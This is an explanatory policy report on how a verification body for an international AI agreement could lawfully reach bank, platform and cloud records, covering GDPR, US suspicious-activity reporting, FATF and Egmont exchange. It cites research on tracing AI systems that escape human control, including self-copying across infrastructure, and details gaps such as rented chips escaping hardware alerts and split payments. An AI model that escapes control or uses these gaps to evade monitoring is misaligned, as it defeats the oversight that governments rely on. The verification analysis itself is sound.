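# Legal routes for giving an AI verification body access to platform, payment and network data

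## What the verification body would need and who holds it

Researchers have proposed international agreements to limit or temporarily halt the development of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Governments that signed one would want to check each other's compliance, as they do under treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, and a verification body would do this checking. Its inspectors could visit a data centre that a government has declared and count the chips in it. It would be harder to deal with an undeclared programme, which is AI development or deployment that the agreement obliges a party to declare but that somebody has kept hidden.

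Hidden programmes still have to rent computers, pay invoices, open accounts and send data over networks. Each of these leaves a record with a company that may know nothing about the programme. Banks, online platforms, cloud companies and network operators hold most of these records, and the law restricts who may receive them.

### A body that exists only on paper

No such agreement is in force, and no international organisation has the legal power to demand private records to check one. The closest existing bodies are the AI safety institutes, which are state-backed technical units in countries including the United Kingdom, the United States and Japan. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) found that these institutes have no binding regulatory authority and work within a single country's jurisdiction. The British institute tests some models before release, but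 only because the companies let it. Some laws require AI developers to report to domestic authorities. The new international monitor that Bollinger and colleagues propose would cost about $50 million for its first two or three years, and it would have no power to compel access either.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, includes a draft treaty. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic steps a computer performs) and require approval for runs above 10²². Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors would have to be in a monitored facility.

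An Executive Council, at first just the two leading powers, would decide by consensus, and each member could veto the Coalition Technical Body, which does the daily work. Under Article X, that body's Information Consolidation division receives findings from the parties' own intelligence services and coordinates their monitoring. The proposal does not give the technical body a self-sufficient intelligence service. Its stated reasons are that such a service would be unprecedented, and unnecessary because states already have strong reasons to watch one another for a threat this grave. This reasoning is strongest for the United States and China, which have large services. A smaller party would depend heavily on what others chose to share.

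Article X also commits each party to use its national technical means, the treaty term for a state's own intelligence tools. The other parties may not interfere with those tools or deliberately conceal things in ways that impede them. The wording follows the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. But the draft defines national technical means as satellite, aerial, cyber, signals and imagery capabilities and other remote sensing, and doesn't mention bank ledgers or platform accounts. On a plain reading, a government could forbid its banks to answer foreign enquiries without breaking either rule, because the ban neither interferes with remote sensing nor hides anything from it. A rival intelligence service might still hack the ledgers, which the word "cyber" seems to allow, but it could be reluctant to share what it found.

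The draft comes closer to private records in two places. Before a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, the Executive Council may ask parties and non-parties for more information, but that clause does not let it give orders to a company. An appendix on locating existing chips goes further. Domestic authorities would obtain several years of sales records from chip makers and server vendors, and international inspectors could check samples. These records identify buyers but not the people who later rent the chips. They also reveal little about the black market, through which Scher and colleagues think smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

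### What open sources miss

Bollinger and colleagues examined a version of the question of how much investigators could learn without any legal access. They put it to practitioners in AI security, cybersecurity, human rights investigation and open-source intelligence (drawing conclusions from publicly available information). They were studying AI systems that escape human control, not treaty violations, but an escaped AI agent would need much of what a hidden programme needs: computing power, network connections and some way to pay.

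One study used 14 interviews and a literature review to compile 12 observable traces, and rated each for feasibility and for its value as evidence. User-reported transcripts of AI misbehaviour scored high on both. The feasibility rating depends on the observer's access for only one trace, which covers unexpected external connections or a system copying itself across infrastructure. Detecting this trace has low feasibility from open sources and high feasibility with regulatory access, but its value as evidence is high in both cases.

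Investigators have public access to historical records of which domain names pointed to which addresses, logs of security certificates, and some data about hosting. From these they may learn that a server exists and roughly where it is. Finding out who rents it, who pays, how many chips it uses and what connects to it requires cloud logs, billing records and network-flow data, all of which are privately held. One interviewee called voluntary sharing of such data "deeply unlikely" and saw regulation as the only realistic mechanism. Bollinger and colleagues agree that this is true in the long run but doubt that mandatory disclosure could pass in the present political climate. For now, they suggest incentives for voluntary sharing, modelled on the consortia in which financial firms exchange signs of fraud.

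Their ratings deserve some caution because they are working judgements, the infrastructure chapter rests on four interviews, and there is no confirmed case of a rogue AI to test them on. Part of the method also transfers poorly to verification. An investigator hunting an escaped agent can look for behaviour that no human would produce, but a hidden programme may consist of people doing ordinary commercial things. An AI security engineer told the researchers about years of attempts to flag abnormal server or browser behaviour automatically: "we never really succeeded at that." Signatures that human analysts had written for known threats worked better. This suggests that a large volume of records would be of limited use to a verification body that does not yet know what it is looking for.

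Records may also be missing. Some providers of AI models let business customers switch off the logging of inputs and outputs, and will delete stored records on request. A programme that runs its own models on its own chips at home leaves almost nothing for an outsider to find.

### Following the money

Several proposals for verifying AI agreements include financial intelligence, the analysis of payments for signs of hidden activity. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists it as one of ten methods. Banks would flag large or unusual purchases of specialised AI hardware and watch payments to known chip makers, and analysts would compare the results with customs data. The paper cites the precedent of the suspicious-activity report (SAR), which a bank must send confidentially to the authorities when a transaction looks suspicious. In one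 American case from the early 2010s, a SAR led investigators to an international bribery scheme and to the seizure of more than $100 million. The paper also notes that buyers could evade such a system by purchasing through shell companies.

They class financial intelligence as a national technical means, which a state can use without the suspect's consent. A state can do this for payments that pass through its own banks, but for other payments it needs help from another country or a spy.

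Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also think covert projects may leave a money trail. They rate following it as highly feasible and think governments could have the method working in under a year. However, they are considering a state that spends billions of dollars on AI and perhaps billions more on defeating the checks, and such a state can pay domestic suppliers through domestic banks. They also doubt that know-your-customer rules, which require firms to identify their clients, would be applicable in international verification, and they put more trust in tracking chips from the factory onwards.

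By June 2026 the idea had narrowed. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, catalogues 28 mechanisms for checking a ban on certain kinds of AI research. He suggests that states might use financial intelligence to detect chip rentals or hiring when monitoring known high-risk targets. For finding targets that nobody has yet identified, he turns to human sources, intercepted signals and published material. He considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and small ones may be impossible to find. He cites an estimate that about half the innovations behind two leading models needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop, and he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

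*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists distributed training, in which many separate sites work on one model, among the developments that make inspections for hidden clusters less reliable. But spreading the hardware across sites requires more purchases, leases and network links. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) therefore rates financial and procurement intelligence as very well suited to detecting distributed training, and compares the task to catching people who split bank transactions to stay under a reporting limit.

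### An invented programme and its records

In a hypothetical case, a developer works in a country that filters its internet and has joined an agreement that requires any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP to be declared. The developer declares nothing. A shell company in another country rents AI chips from a cloud provider in the United States and pays through a European bank. It also runs 300 accounts on a large online platform, where the finished model talks to the public under invented names.

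Renting AI chips requires much smaller payments than buying them. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 1,000 H100s at full speed reach 10²⁴ FLOP in just under 12 days, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, 1,000 would cost some $31 million. Renting them for 23 days, enough time to do the same work at half speed, would cost about $1.1 million at an assumed price of two dollars per chip per hour. A bank might notice a $31 million purchase of AI hardware, but it probably would not notice monthly invoices from a well-known cloud company. The rentals also would not trigger the alert that Wasil and colleagues propose, which covers hardware purchases.

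| Kind of record | Who holds it | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Social networks and other online services | Sign-up details, login times and addresses, shared devices; here, that one operator runs the 300 accounts | Who built the model behind them |
| Payment | Banks, card companies and payment networks | Payer, payee, amount, date and the identity papers behind an account; here, who funds the shell company and whom it pays | What the rented chips were doing |
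| Network | Cloud providers, internet providers and operators of long-distance links | Customer details, type and number of machines, hours of use, addresses that connect, volume of traffic; here, the size of the rental and where its users appear to log in from | The true location of a user who connects through an intermediary |

Most of what the body would need is non-content data, meaning records about an account or a communication rather than what anyone said in it. No single holder has enough of this data. Staff at the bank see a small foreign company that pays its bills, staff at the cloud provider see a customer with a large but lawful order, and the platform's moderators see some suspicious accounts. The records of the developer's payroll, domestic bank accounts and local internet traffic are in its home country, where foreign authorities cannot compel anyone to produce them.

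If Scher and colleagues' agreement were fully in force, it would ban a run of this size. Inspectors would be monitoring the chips in the American data centre, and the programme would need to disguise its work or split it up. But their plan starts with voluntary disclosures and advance notice of large runs, and at that stage no inspector would be on site. Even perfect monitoring of the chips would show only that a run was taking place. The verification body would also need the customer file and the bank account to connect the run to the developer.

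### Reports, queries and bulk access

Authorities obtain private records in three main ways. A compelled report is information that a company must send without being asked when an event specified in law occurs, as with a suspicious activity report (SAR). A targeted query is a request for records about a named person, account, company or address. Bulk access gives authorities a whole body of records, most of them about people under no suspicion.

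A compelled report works only if the company's staff can recognise what triggers it. A rule expressed in chip-hours could work for the cloud provider, which knows how many chips the shell company rents and for how long. The bank couldn't apply that rule, because it knows only the amounts paid.

A targeted query could reach all three holders in the example, but only if the verification body already had the shell company's name. For an undeclared programme, it would lack that name, though a whistleblower, a compelled report or an intelligence service might supply it. With bulk access, the body could instead look for the company by searching everyone's payments or connections for a pattern, but this is the most intrusive option. Scher warns that verification tools without adequate safeguards could serve political repression or excessive surveillance, and a standing copy of a bank's transactions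 could clearly be misused in these ways.

Privacy law restricts each route. The European bank must follow the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. The shell company's balance is not in itself personal data, because the company is not a natural person, but the names of its director and of whoever signs its transfers are. The IP addresses from which people log in are also personal data in many cases, because an internet provider can match them to a subscriber.

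The GDPR requires anyone who handles personal data to have at least one of six legal bases, such as the person's consent, the performance of a contract or a legal obligation. A bank that must hand records to an authority will normally rely on a legal obligation, which has to come from EU law or the law of a member state. A letter from a verification body would not create such an obligation, and an AI agreement could do so only once EU or national law gave it that effect.

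Purpose limitation is the rule that data collected for one purpose may not be freely used for another. The bank copied the director's passport to satisfy money-laundering rules, and the platform logged devices to keep accounts secure, so using either record to check an AI treaty would be a new purpose. The GDPR permits a new purpose if it is compatible with the old one, if the person consents, or if a law provides for it as a necessary and proportionate measure to protect such things as national security or the investigation of crime. The people behind a shell company are unlikely to consent, so a European route would probably need such a law. Its drafters would have to consider where the records go next, because under Article X of Scher and colleagues' text, the technical body passes everything it receives to the United States and China and may not filter any of it. A passport copy from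 a European bank would therefore end up with both governments.

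## Suspicious-activity reports in the United States

A European bank would probably need a new law before it could report on a customer's AI work. American banks already have a general duty to report suspicious customers, and officials have often widened what banks look for without new legislation. The duty comes from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which requires financial firms to keep records and send reports to the Treasury. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau that receives and analyses them as the national financial intelligence unit (FIU).

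### From an alert to a filing

Suppose the shell company in the earlier example opens its account in New York instead of Europe. It receives $400,000 from a trading firm abroad and two days later sends nearly all of it to a cloud provider. The bank's monitoring software raises an alert because a new customer has moved a large sum straight through its account. A compliance employee then has to decide whether to file a suspicious-activity report (SAR).

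Banks, casinos, money transmitters, securities brokers, insurers and some other financial firms must file suspicious-activity reports, but cloud companies and chip sellers do not have to. eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* requires a bank to report a transaction of at least $5,000 if the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money comes from illegal activity, that the customer is disguising its source or ownership as part of a plan to evade a federal law, or that the customer arranged the payment to evade the Bank Secrecy Act itself, for instance by splitting up cash deposits. The bank must also report a transaction of that size that has no apparent lawful purpose or is out of character for the customer, if it has looked at the facts and found no reasonable explanation.

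Banking regulators add some reporting duties. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of a manual for bank examiners, lists suspected crimes of $5,000 or more when the bank can identify a suspect, crimes of $25,000 or more when it can't, and wrongdoing by bank insiders at any amount.

The New York payment is far above these thresholds, so the decision depends on the explanation for it. A software company paying a cloud bill has an obvious explanation, and the employee may close the alert. If the company has no website and its director can't describe the product, the employee would probably file a report.

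The bank has 30 calendar days to file a report after it first detects the suspicious facts, or 60 if it has no suspect at first. It must telephone the police at once only for violations that need immediate attention, such as ongoing money laundering. The filing deadlines are slow for AI verification. The rental in the earlier example lasted 23 days, so the developer could finish training and leave before the report was due.

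The statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *31 U.S.C. § 5318*, prohibits a bank that files a suspicious-activity report (SAR), its past and present staff, and any official who knows of the report from telling the people involved that it exists. A bank that receives a subpoena for a SAR must refuse to produce it and must notify FinCEN. The ban doesn't cover the facts behind the report, as FinCEN and four banking regulators reminded banks in September 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), they confirmed that a bank may ask a customer where money came from, or explain that it closed an account over suspected fraud. A careful developer might infer from either that a SAR was filed.

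Customers who do find out about a report cannot successfully sue over it, because the statute shields the bank and its employees from liability under federal law, state law and contract. This protection applies even if the suspicion was wrong.

### Who reads the reports

Banks and other firms filed 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports (SARs) in the year to September 2025, up from 4.7 million the year before, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). They also filed 21.5 million reports of cash transactions above $10,000, which they must submit even when nothing looks suspicious. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024*, ten firms filed about 45% of all SARs. If officials wanted banks to watch for undeclared AI work, they could reach the sources of nearly half of them by briefing ten compliance departments.

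FinCEN keeps suspicious-activity reports in one database. In fiscal 2025, 464 federal, state and local agencies could search it, including police forces, regulators and national security agencies. More than 12,000 people had access the year before. Users ran 2.52 million searches through FinCEN's own tool, and some federal agencies ran another 61 million through links built into their own systems. None of these searches requires a court order. An American agency assigned to check an AI agreement would therefore ask to join an existing system.

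### Sending names to banks

Section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 lets law enforcement agencies ask banks, through FinCEN, about people or companies that the agencies reasonably suspect, on credible evidence, of terrorism or money laundering. FinCEN normally sends banks a list of names every two weeks. Banks then have two weeks to compare the list with accounts from the past year and certain transactions from the past six months. A bank that finds a match reports only that it has one, and the agency needs a subpoena or a similar order to see the records.

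In fiscal 2025 FinCEN handled 1,065 such requests from 114 agencies, covering 6,883 subjects. It sent the names to 13,887 institutions, which reported 64,259 matches, about nine per subject. Once investigators had a shell company's name, few tools could find its American accounts faster.

A verification body could not use the system as it stands. Among foreign agencies, only some law enforcement agencies can use it, and only to investigate terrorism or money laundering, neither of which includes failing to declare a training run. American money-laundering law covers money that comes from or promotes crimes on a statutory list. Congress would have to add undeclared AI work to that list or amend section 314(a).

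Section 314(b) lets financial firms voluntarily share information with each other, protected from lawsuits, to identify money laundering or terrorist activity. The shell company's bank could ask the cloud provider's bank what it knows about the customer if it suspected laundering and both banks had registered with FinCEN. More than 7,200 firms registered in fiscal 2025, about half as many as receive the 314(a) lists. They cited such exchanges in about 65,480 SARs, over a third more than in the previous year. Section 314(b) sharing is an existing American version of the fraud-sharing consortia that Bollinger and colleagues want AI and infrastructure companies to copy.

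### Adding a subject without a new statute

FinCEN uses advisories, alerts and notices to draw banks' attention to new subjects. In a typical one, FinCEN describes a scheme, lists red flags (signs that should make staff look more closely) and asks filers to include a set phrase in their reports so that investigators can search for it. These publications don't change the legal triggers for filing. FinCEN's list of these phrases has seven entries from the first seven months of 2026, including ones on student-aid fraud and human trafficking around the football World Cup.

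Export controls are the closest precedent for AI. In June 2022 and May 2023, FinCEN and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces those controls, asked banks to look for Russian attempts to evade them. FinCEN later counted nearly $1 billion in suspicious activity in the resulting reports. According to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN and BIS Issue Joint Notice Emphasizing That Financial Institutions Should Monitor*, the reports gave BIS agents leads and supported additions to the Entity List, the register of foreign parties that face special licensing rules for American goods.

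In November 2023, FinCEN and BIS extended the method to the rest of the world with the phrase "FIN-2023-GLOBALEXPORT", in a joint notice titled *FinCEN and the U.S. Department of Commerce’s Bureau of Industry and Security* (2023). The notice lists AI chips and graphics processors among the goods that banks should scrutinise. Its red flags include a buyer with almost no web presence, a customer who won't identify the end user, goods that don't fit the buyer's business, and a price far above the market. According to FinCEN, BIS gives priority to cases about advanced semiconductors and similar technologies.

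Banks used the new phrase in only about 250 SARs in fiscal 2024, while an alert about a pandemic tax credit drew 1,250. The low number could mean that evasion seldom passes through American banks, that staff don't recognise it, or that they report it without the phrase. Several of the red flags also depend on shipping documents. A bank may see a bill of lading and a consignee when it finances a sale of chips, but not when it handles a monthly cloud payment.

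FinCEN can go further than issuing a notice by ordering extra reporting in a particular geographic area for a limited time. Under one such order, money transmitters in parts of Texas and New Mexico must report cash transactions between $1,000 and $10,000 until March 2027. An order about payments for computing power would be a new use of this authority and would still have to serve the purposes of the Bank Secrecy Act.

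### Undeclared AI work as a subject

As of July 2026, FinCEN had no search phrase for undeclared AI development. The nearest entry on its list concerns criminals who use deepfakes to defraud banks. Whether FinCEN could add a phrase for undeclared development depends on the legal status of such development under American law.

Congress allowed the Treasury to require reports of any suspicious transaction relevant to "a possible violation of law or regulation", even if the violation is not a crime. Export control already works partly in this way, since BIS can impose administrative penalties on companies that never meant to break the rules. If a federal regulation required developers to declare large training runs or face a civil fine, FinCEN could probably publish red flags for evading it.

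FinCEN could do much less under an agreement that the United States had signed but not turned into domestic law. Banks could still report payments that made no sense. But the protection for voluntary reports also refers to possible violations of law or regulation, so a bank that reported a customer for lawful AI work might be open to a lawsuit. The developer in the example has broken its own country's declaration rule, whereas the SAR rule on disguised funds refers to plans to evade federal law. An American regulation would therefore have to cover foreign customers of American cloud providers as well as American developers.

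FinCEN's notices can also change with the government's politics. In June 2026 it issued an advisory about people without permission to work and their employers. Associated Press' *Treasury Warns Banks of 'Red Flags' Tied to Undocumented Customers* (2026) describes the advisory as part of the Trump administration's clampdown on immigration. In January 2025 FinCEN rescinded two alerts, both less than a year old, about the financing of violence by Israeli settlers in the West Bank. A government that lost interest in an AI agreement could also withdraw a notice about it.

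### Passing reports to an international body

Even if a notice brought useful reports to FinCEN, the SAR rule forbids officials to disclose a report, or even its existence, except as needed for official duties under the Bank Secrecy Act. A second regulation, reprinted in BankersOnline's *Availability of information*, allows the Treasury Secretary to give information from reports to federal, state, local and foreign government agencies. The head of the agency must ask in writing and state the criminal, tax or regulatory purpose. The provision for government agencies doesn't mention international organisations. FinCEN also exchanges information with its counterparts abroad.

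The Secretary has broader discretion to disclose information for any reason consistent with the Act's purposes. A government lawyer could argue that this covers a treaty body, but those purposes centre on financial crime, tax and regulatory investigations, and protection against terrorism. The argument would be much easier to make if evading the AI agreement also breached American regulations.

Sharing reports with China would be politically difficult. In 2020 Congress told the Treasury to set up a pilot programme in which American banks could share SAR information with their own foreign branches, but it excluded branches in China and Russia unless the Treasury made an exception on national security grounds. Scher and colleagues' technical body would pass every report on to Beijing. Legislators who would not let an American bank send a report to its own Shanghai branch without such an exception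 are unlikely to let the Treasury Secretary decide whether to allow this.

Congress could add a verification body to the organisations that can receive SARs. The statute in Civic Source's *Availability of reports* already gives access to some non-government bodies, the self-regulatory organisations that police securities and futures markets. Without such an amendment, American investigators could treat a SAR as a lead, obtain the underlying bank records with a subpoena if they had the power to issue one, and give the verification body a finding based on those records. They would not have to reveal that a SAR existed, but the other parties to the agreement would have to trust the American account of evidence they had not seen.

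### Why customers have little protection

The Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *United States v. Miller* is the legal basis for searching bank records without a warrant. Federal agents investigating Mitch Miller over an unregistered whiskey still used defective subpoenas to get his cheques and deposit slips from two banks. Miller argued that this violated the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. The Court held that he had no legitimate expectation of privacy in the papers, because they were the banks' business records and a customer who reveals his affairs to a bank takes the risk that it will pass them on to the government. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court declined to extend this reasoning to a long record of a phone's movements, but it did not overrule *Miller*.

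Congress responded to *Miller* with the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978. A federal agency that wants a customer's bank records now needs the customer's consent, a warrant, a subpoena or a formal written request. In most cases it must also notify the customer, who can object in court.

The Act would give little protection to the people behind an undeclared programme. It covers only individuals and partnerships of up to five people, so a shell company has no rights under it. It doesn't let banks withhold reports that another federal law requires, including SARs, and it has special procedures for foreign intelligence work. It restricts only federal agencies, so it would not bind or help a verification body.

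Bank records are therefore legally easier to obtain in the United States than in Europe. Because the Constitution places few limits on how a verification body could use these records, the drafters of an AI agreement would have to write their own.

### Looking for 50 reports among 4.7 million

Even with full access, a verification body would have trouble finding the right reports. Suppose that 50 of the 4.7 million SARs filed in fiscal 2024 concerned undeclared AI programmes, and that a filter caught 80% of the relevant reports and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others. These rates are invented and generous. The filter would find 40 of the 50 relevant reports but also flag about 4,700 irrelevant ones. Analysts would then have to read about 4,740 reports, fewer than 1% of them relevant.

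| Share of irrelevant reports wrongly flagged | False alarms | True hits | Chance that a flagged report is relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47,000 | 40 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 4,700 | 40 | 0.8% |
| 0.01% | 470 | 40 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 47 | 40 | 46% |

At two hours per report, 4,740 reports would take about 9,500 hours, or roughly five analysts working for a year. A government could easily afford that. The intrusion is harder to justify, because the analysts would open nearly 120 irrelevant reports for every relevant one, many of them about people who had done nothing wrong. They would also miss ten relevant reports.

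The search phrases help because a person makes a judgement before the filter is applied. If ten of the 250 reports tagged for export-control evasion were relevant to an AI agreement, an analyst who read only those 250 would find one relevant report in every 25, without any software. The whole example assumes, however, that banks had reported all 50 programmes.

### Whether banks report too much

Bankers have complained for years that the system produces too many reports of too little use. The incentives favour filing, because a bank that misses a suspicious customer may pay a heavy fine, while one that files needlessly loses some staff time and has legal protection against the customer. FinCEN's civil penalties came to more than $1.3 billion in fiscal 2025. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, surveyed 19 institutions for a 2018 study. Among those that kept count,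 the median share of SARs that led to any follow-up from law enforcement was 4%. EconoTimes' *FinCEN Cites $8 Billion in Potentially Suspicious Payment Flows* (November 2026) reports that FinCEN says the filings can include lawful activity and do not confirm that a crime took place.

Defenders of the system reply that the 4% figure understates how often reports are used, because investigators can read a report in the database without contacting the bank. A report may also become useful years later, when the same name turns up in another case. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, searched the database in 94% of their cases in fiscal 2025. Of the investigations they opened, 11.7% began with a filing under the Bank Secrecy Act, and nine in ten of those filings were SARs.

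That last figure is the most informative that FinCEN publishes, because it counts cases that reports started. FinCEN also says that 88.6% of the tax investigators' new cases had at least one filing linked to the main subject. This means less than it seems to, because firms send in more than 26 million SARs and cash reports a year and many business owners would have a filing anyway. Across five FBI programmes, about 20,000 of the SARs filed in fiscal 2025 named people under investigation, or about 0.4% of the year's total. Other agencies use the reports too, so the share for all agencies must be higher. In a FinCEN survey of about 1,400 users, 90% said that the data helped them find new leads, although FinCEN warns that the low response rate may limit the survey's value.

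In a note in the U.S. Code (2020), Congress asked for figures on how often reported data lead to a subpoena, a warrant or action by an intelligence agency, and on how long this takes. FinCEN's review for 2025 gives no such rate for SARs as a whole. The available evidence suggests that the database works better for looking up a known suspect than for finding an unknown one. Even the tax investigators, who specialise in financial cases, trace only about a tenth of their new cases to a SAR.

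### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

Regulators have begun to ease the pressure to file. In October 2025 FinCEN and the banking regulators told banks that a cash transaction just under $10,000 does not by itself require a SAR, and that they need not document each decision not to file. In April 2026 FinCEN and three of the regulators proposed new rules for banks' anti-money-laundering programmes, and the Federal Reserve proposed matching ones in July. Under the proposals, banks would build FinCEN's official priorities into their risk assessments and concentrate on higher-risk customers. According to Morrison Foerster, supervisors would pursue "significant or systemic" failures and focus less on technical ones. Haque (2026), in *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform*, describes a debate over whether the overhaul will make supervision smarter or weaker.

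The proposals would make the official priorities more important for AI verification. If the Treasury added evasion of an AI agreement to them, every bank would have to consider it in its risk assessment, which a notice can't make banks do. If the Treasury didn't add it, banks would have a good reason to spend less time on unusual payments to cloud companies.

Another reform makes it harder to find out who owns a shell company. In August 2026 FinCEN permanently exempted American companies from reporting their owners to it, confirming an interim rule of March 2025. Only some foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report, and they need to report only their non-American owners. A developer could therefore rent chips through a Delaware company without its owner appearing in FinCEN's register. The company's bank would normally still ask who owned it.

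In November 2026 FinCEN also withdrew a six-year-old plan to lower the threshold for collecting identifying details on cross-border transfers from $3,000 to $250 and to apply the requirement to cryptocurrency, as Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reports. The withdrawal helps a developer who splits a $1.1 million cloud bill into small payments or pays in cryptocurrency, but makes no difference to one who pays it in one bank transfer.

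## The FATF and the exchange of financial intelligence between countries

American investigators who wanted the European bank's file on the shell company would have to ask the financial intelligence unit of the country where the bank is established, because the bank reports to that unit rather than to FinCEN. Two international organisations shape such requests. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which governments set up in 1989, writes anti-money-laundering standards and grades countries on them. The Egmont Group is the national units' own network, through which they largely exchange transaction records. The FATF collects no such records and the Egmont Group has no central store of bank reports, so a verification body that signed an agreement with both would still have to get its records from the national units.

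### Standards and grades

The FATF Recommendations (FATF, 2012), last amended in June 2026, cover money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons of mass destruction. They are not a treaty, and governments carry them out through their own laws. Recommendation 20 requires countries to make banks report promptly when they suspect that money comes from crime or is linked to terrorism. Recommendation 29 requires a national unit that receives these reports, analyses them and passes the results to the police and other authorities. The unit must also be able to ask a bank for more detail. Recommendation 40 requires governments to let these units, and other authorities such as financial supervisors, help their foreign counterparts quickly and without a formal court procedure.

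Officials from other countries check the results in a "mutual evaluation". They read the laws, visit the country and give separate grades for whether the rules exist and whether they work. The FATF can put a country that does badly on its list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", usually called the grey list. According to FATF (2026), a country on this list has committed to fixing specified weaknesses by agreed dates.

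Evaluators from Namibia's regional group reported serious gaps there in 2022, and the FATF put the country on the grey list in February 2024. Namibia then worked through an action plan, and inspectors visited to confirm the changes. In June 2026, 28 months after listing Namibia, the FATF removed it and Algeria from the list (FATF, 2026). The FATF's demands mostly concern institutions. When Kuwait and Papua New Guinea joined the list in February 2026, the FATF asked them to supervise high-risk firms more closely, improve suspicious-transaction reporting and keep more accurate records of who owns companies (*FATF Gray-lists Kuwait, Papua New Guinea*, 2026).

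The black list covers the worst cases, currently North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. The FATF asks its members to take countermeasures against North Korea and Iran, such as limiting financial dealings with them. For Myanmar it asks only that banks examine customers and payments more carefully. *International cooperation*, a notice from the Finnish financial supervisor FIN-FSA, adds that this should not disrupt humanitarian aid or remittances.

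### Whether listing changes behaviour

The FATF cannot fine anyone, but its lists work because foreign banks and investors treat a listed country as riskier, which makes borrowing and trade more expensive. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing cut capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. The political scientist Julia Morse found in 2019 that listed countries passed laws against terrorist financing sooner than other countries did. Neither result comes from an experiment, and listed countries tend to have other problems that deter investors, but both results are consistent with how governments behave. Of the 22 African states that the FATF grey-listed in its fourth round of evaluations, 14 had completed their action plans and left the list by February 2026, according to the Commonwealth Lawyers Association.

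Leaving the list shows that a government did what the plan required. Critics complain that countries pass the laws and set up the offices but convict few launderers, and the FATF's own evaluations support them. Comsure, a compliance consultancy, reproduces a 2025 announcement that investigating, prosecuting and punishing money laundering remains one of the weakest areas worldwide.

Rich countries also fail to pass on financial intelligence. From June 2017, EU law obliged each national financial intelligence unit to forward reports that concerned another member state. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2019) found that six member states were still not using the forwarding function for information relevant to other member states, and that 16 had sent fewer than 100 such items in 2018.

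The pressure is also weaker on countries with little to lose. North Korea and Iran have been on the FATF's black list for years. A government that has already accepted isolation for the sake of a weapons programme is unlikely to give up a secret AI programme to repair its banks' reputation.

### A request from one unit to another

The Egmont Group has grown from 164 member units in 2019 to 186, according to Money Laundering Bulletin's *Egmont Group looks ahead to more systematic information exchange*. The group's *Principles for Information Exchange Between Financial Intelligence Units* (2025) sets out rules of exchange that are binding on members, and the group has a compliance procedure for units that seriously break them.

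Suppose a whistleblower has named the shell company, evading the AI agreement is a crime in the United States, and FinCEN asks the European unit who is paying into the company's account. FinCEN's request has to describe the case, explain the link to that country and give the reason for asking. It should also state, as far as possible, how FinCEN will use the answer. The request must be no broader than necessary, and if it covers a long period, FinCEN must justify that. FinCEN may write to several units at once only if it can explain what connects those particular countries to the case, so it can't send the name to all 185 other members and wait for a match.

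The European unit then searches its own reports and whatever other records it may consult. It should be able to make the same enquiries for FinCEN that it could make for itself, including asking the bank for more information. What it finds will depend on the country. In 2019 the European Commission asked all the EU's units about their access to 73 kinds of records. Of the 24 that replied, some had direct access to more than 30 and others to fewer than five.

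Egmont Group members are encouraged to send at least a partial or negative reply within 30 business days, or about six weeks. The European financial intelligence units mostly met this deadline in 2019, and five of them answered within a week on average. A reply that took the full six weeks would arrive after the shell company's 23-day rental had ended, but it could still help establish who had paid for the rental.

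Financial intelligence units exchange information on the basis of reciprocity. A unit may refuse a counterpart that doesn't share information in return, has often cooperated badly or can't keep the information safe, but it must explain the refusal. It may not refuse merely because the case also involves tax, because its banks have a duty of secrecy, or because only the other unit is part of a police force. It may refuse because of a domestic investigation only if helping would impede that investigation.

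FinCEN may use the answer only for the purpose it gave, and needs the European unit's permission to use it for anything else or to pass it on. Since 2022, FinCEN has been able to assume permission for the authorities it named in the request unless the European unit expressly refuses. The European unit is supposed to agree wherever possible, but it can refuse if the onward use falls outside its own anti-money-laundering law, could damage a criminal investigation, would be clearly disproportionate or would conflict with basic principles of its legal system.

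The first of these grounds would cause the most trouble for an AI agreement. If undeclared training were a crime in the United States but not in the European country, the European unit could send FinCEN the payer's name but forbid it to tell the officials who enforce the AI rules. A similar problem arose with Cum-Ex, a tax fraud that cost European governments about €55 billion. According to the European Commission, units had information about the scheme but could not share it with the tax authorities at the time.

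If FinCEN sent its request to the financial intelligence unit in the developer's home state, it would have to describe its evidence to a government that may be running the programme. That government could reply that it had found nothing, and Egmont has no inspectors to check the answer. For a state-backed programme, investigators would therefore do better to ask only the countries that host the bank and the shell company.

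### A verification body as an outsider

A verification body couldn't join the Egmont Group, because it wouldn't be a national financial intelligence unit. It would also have little intelligence to offer in return, since banks wouldn't send it reports of suspicious transactions.

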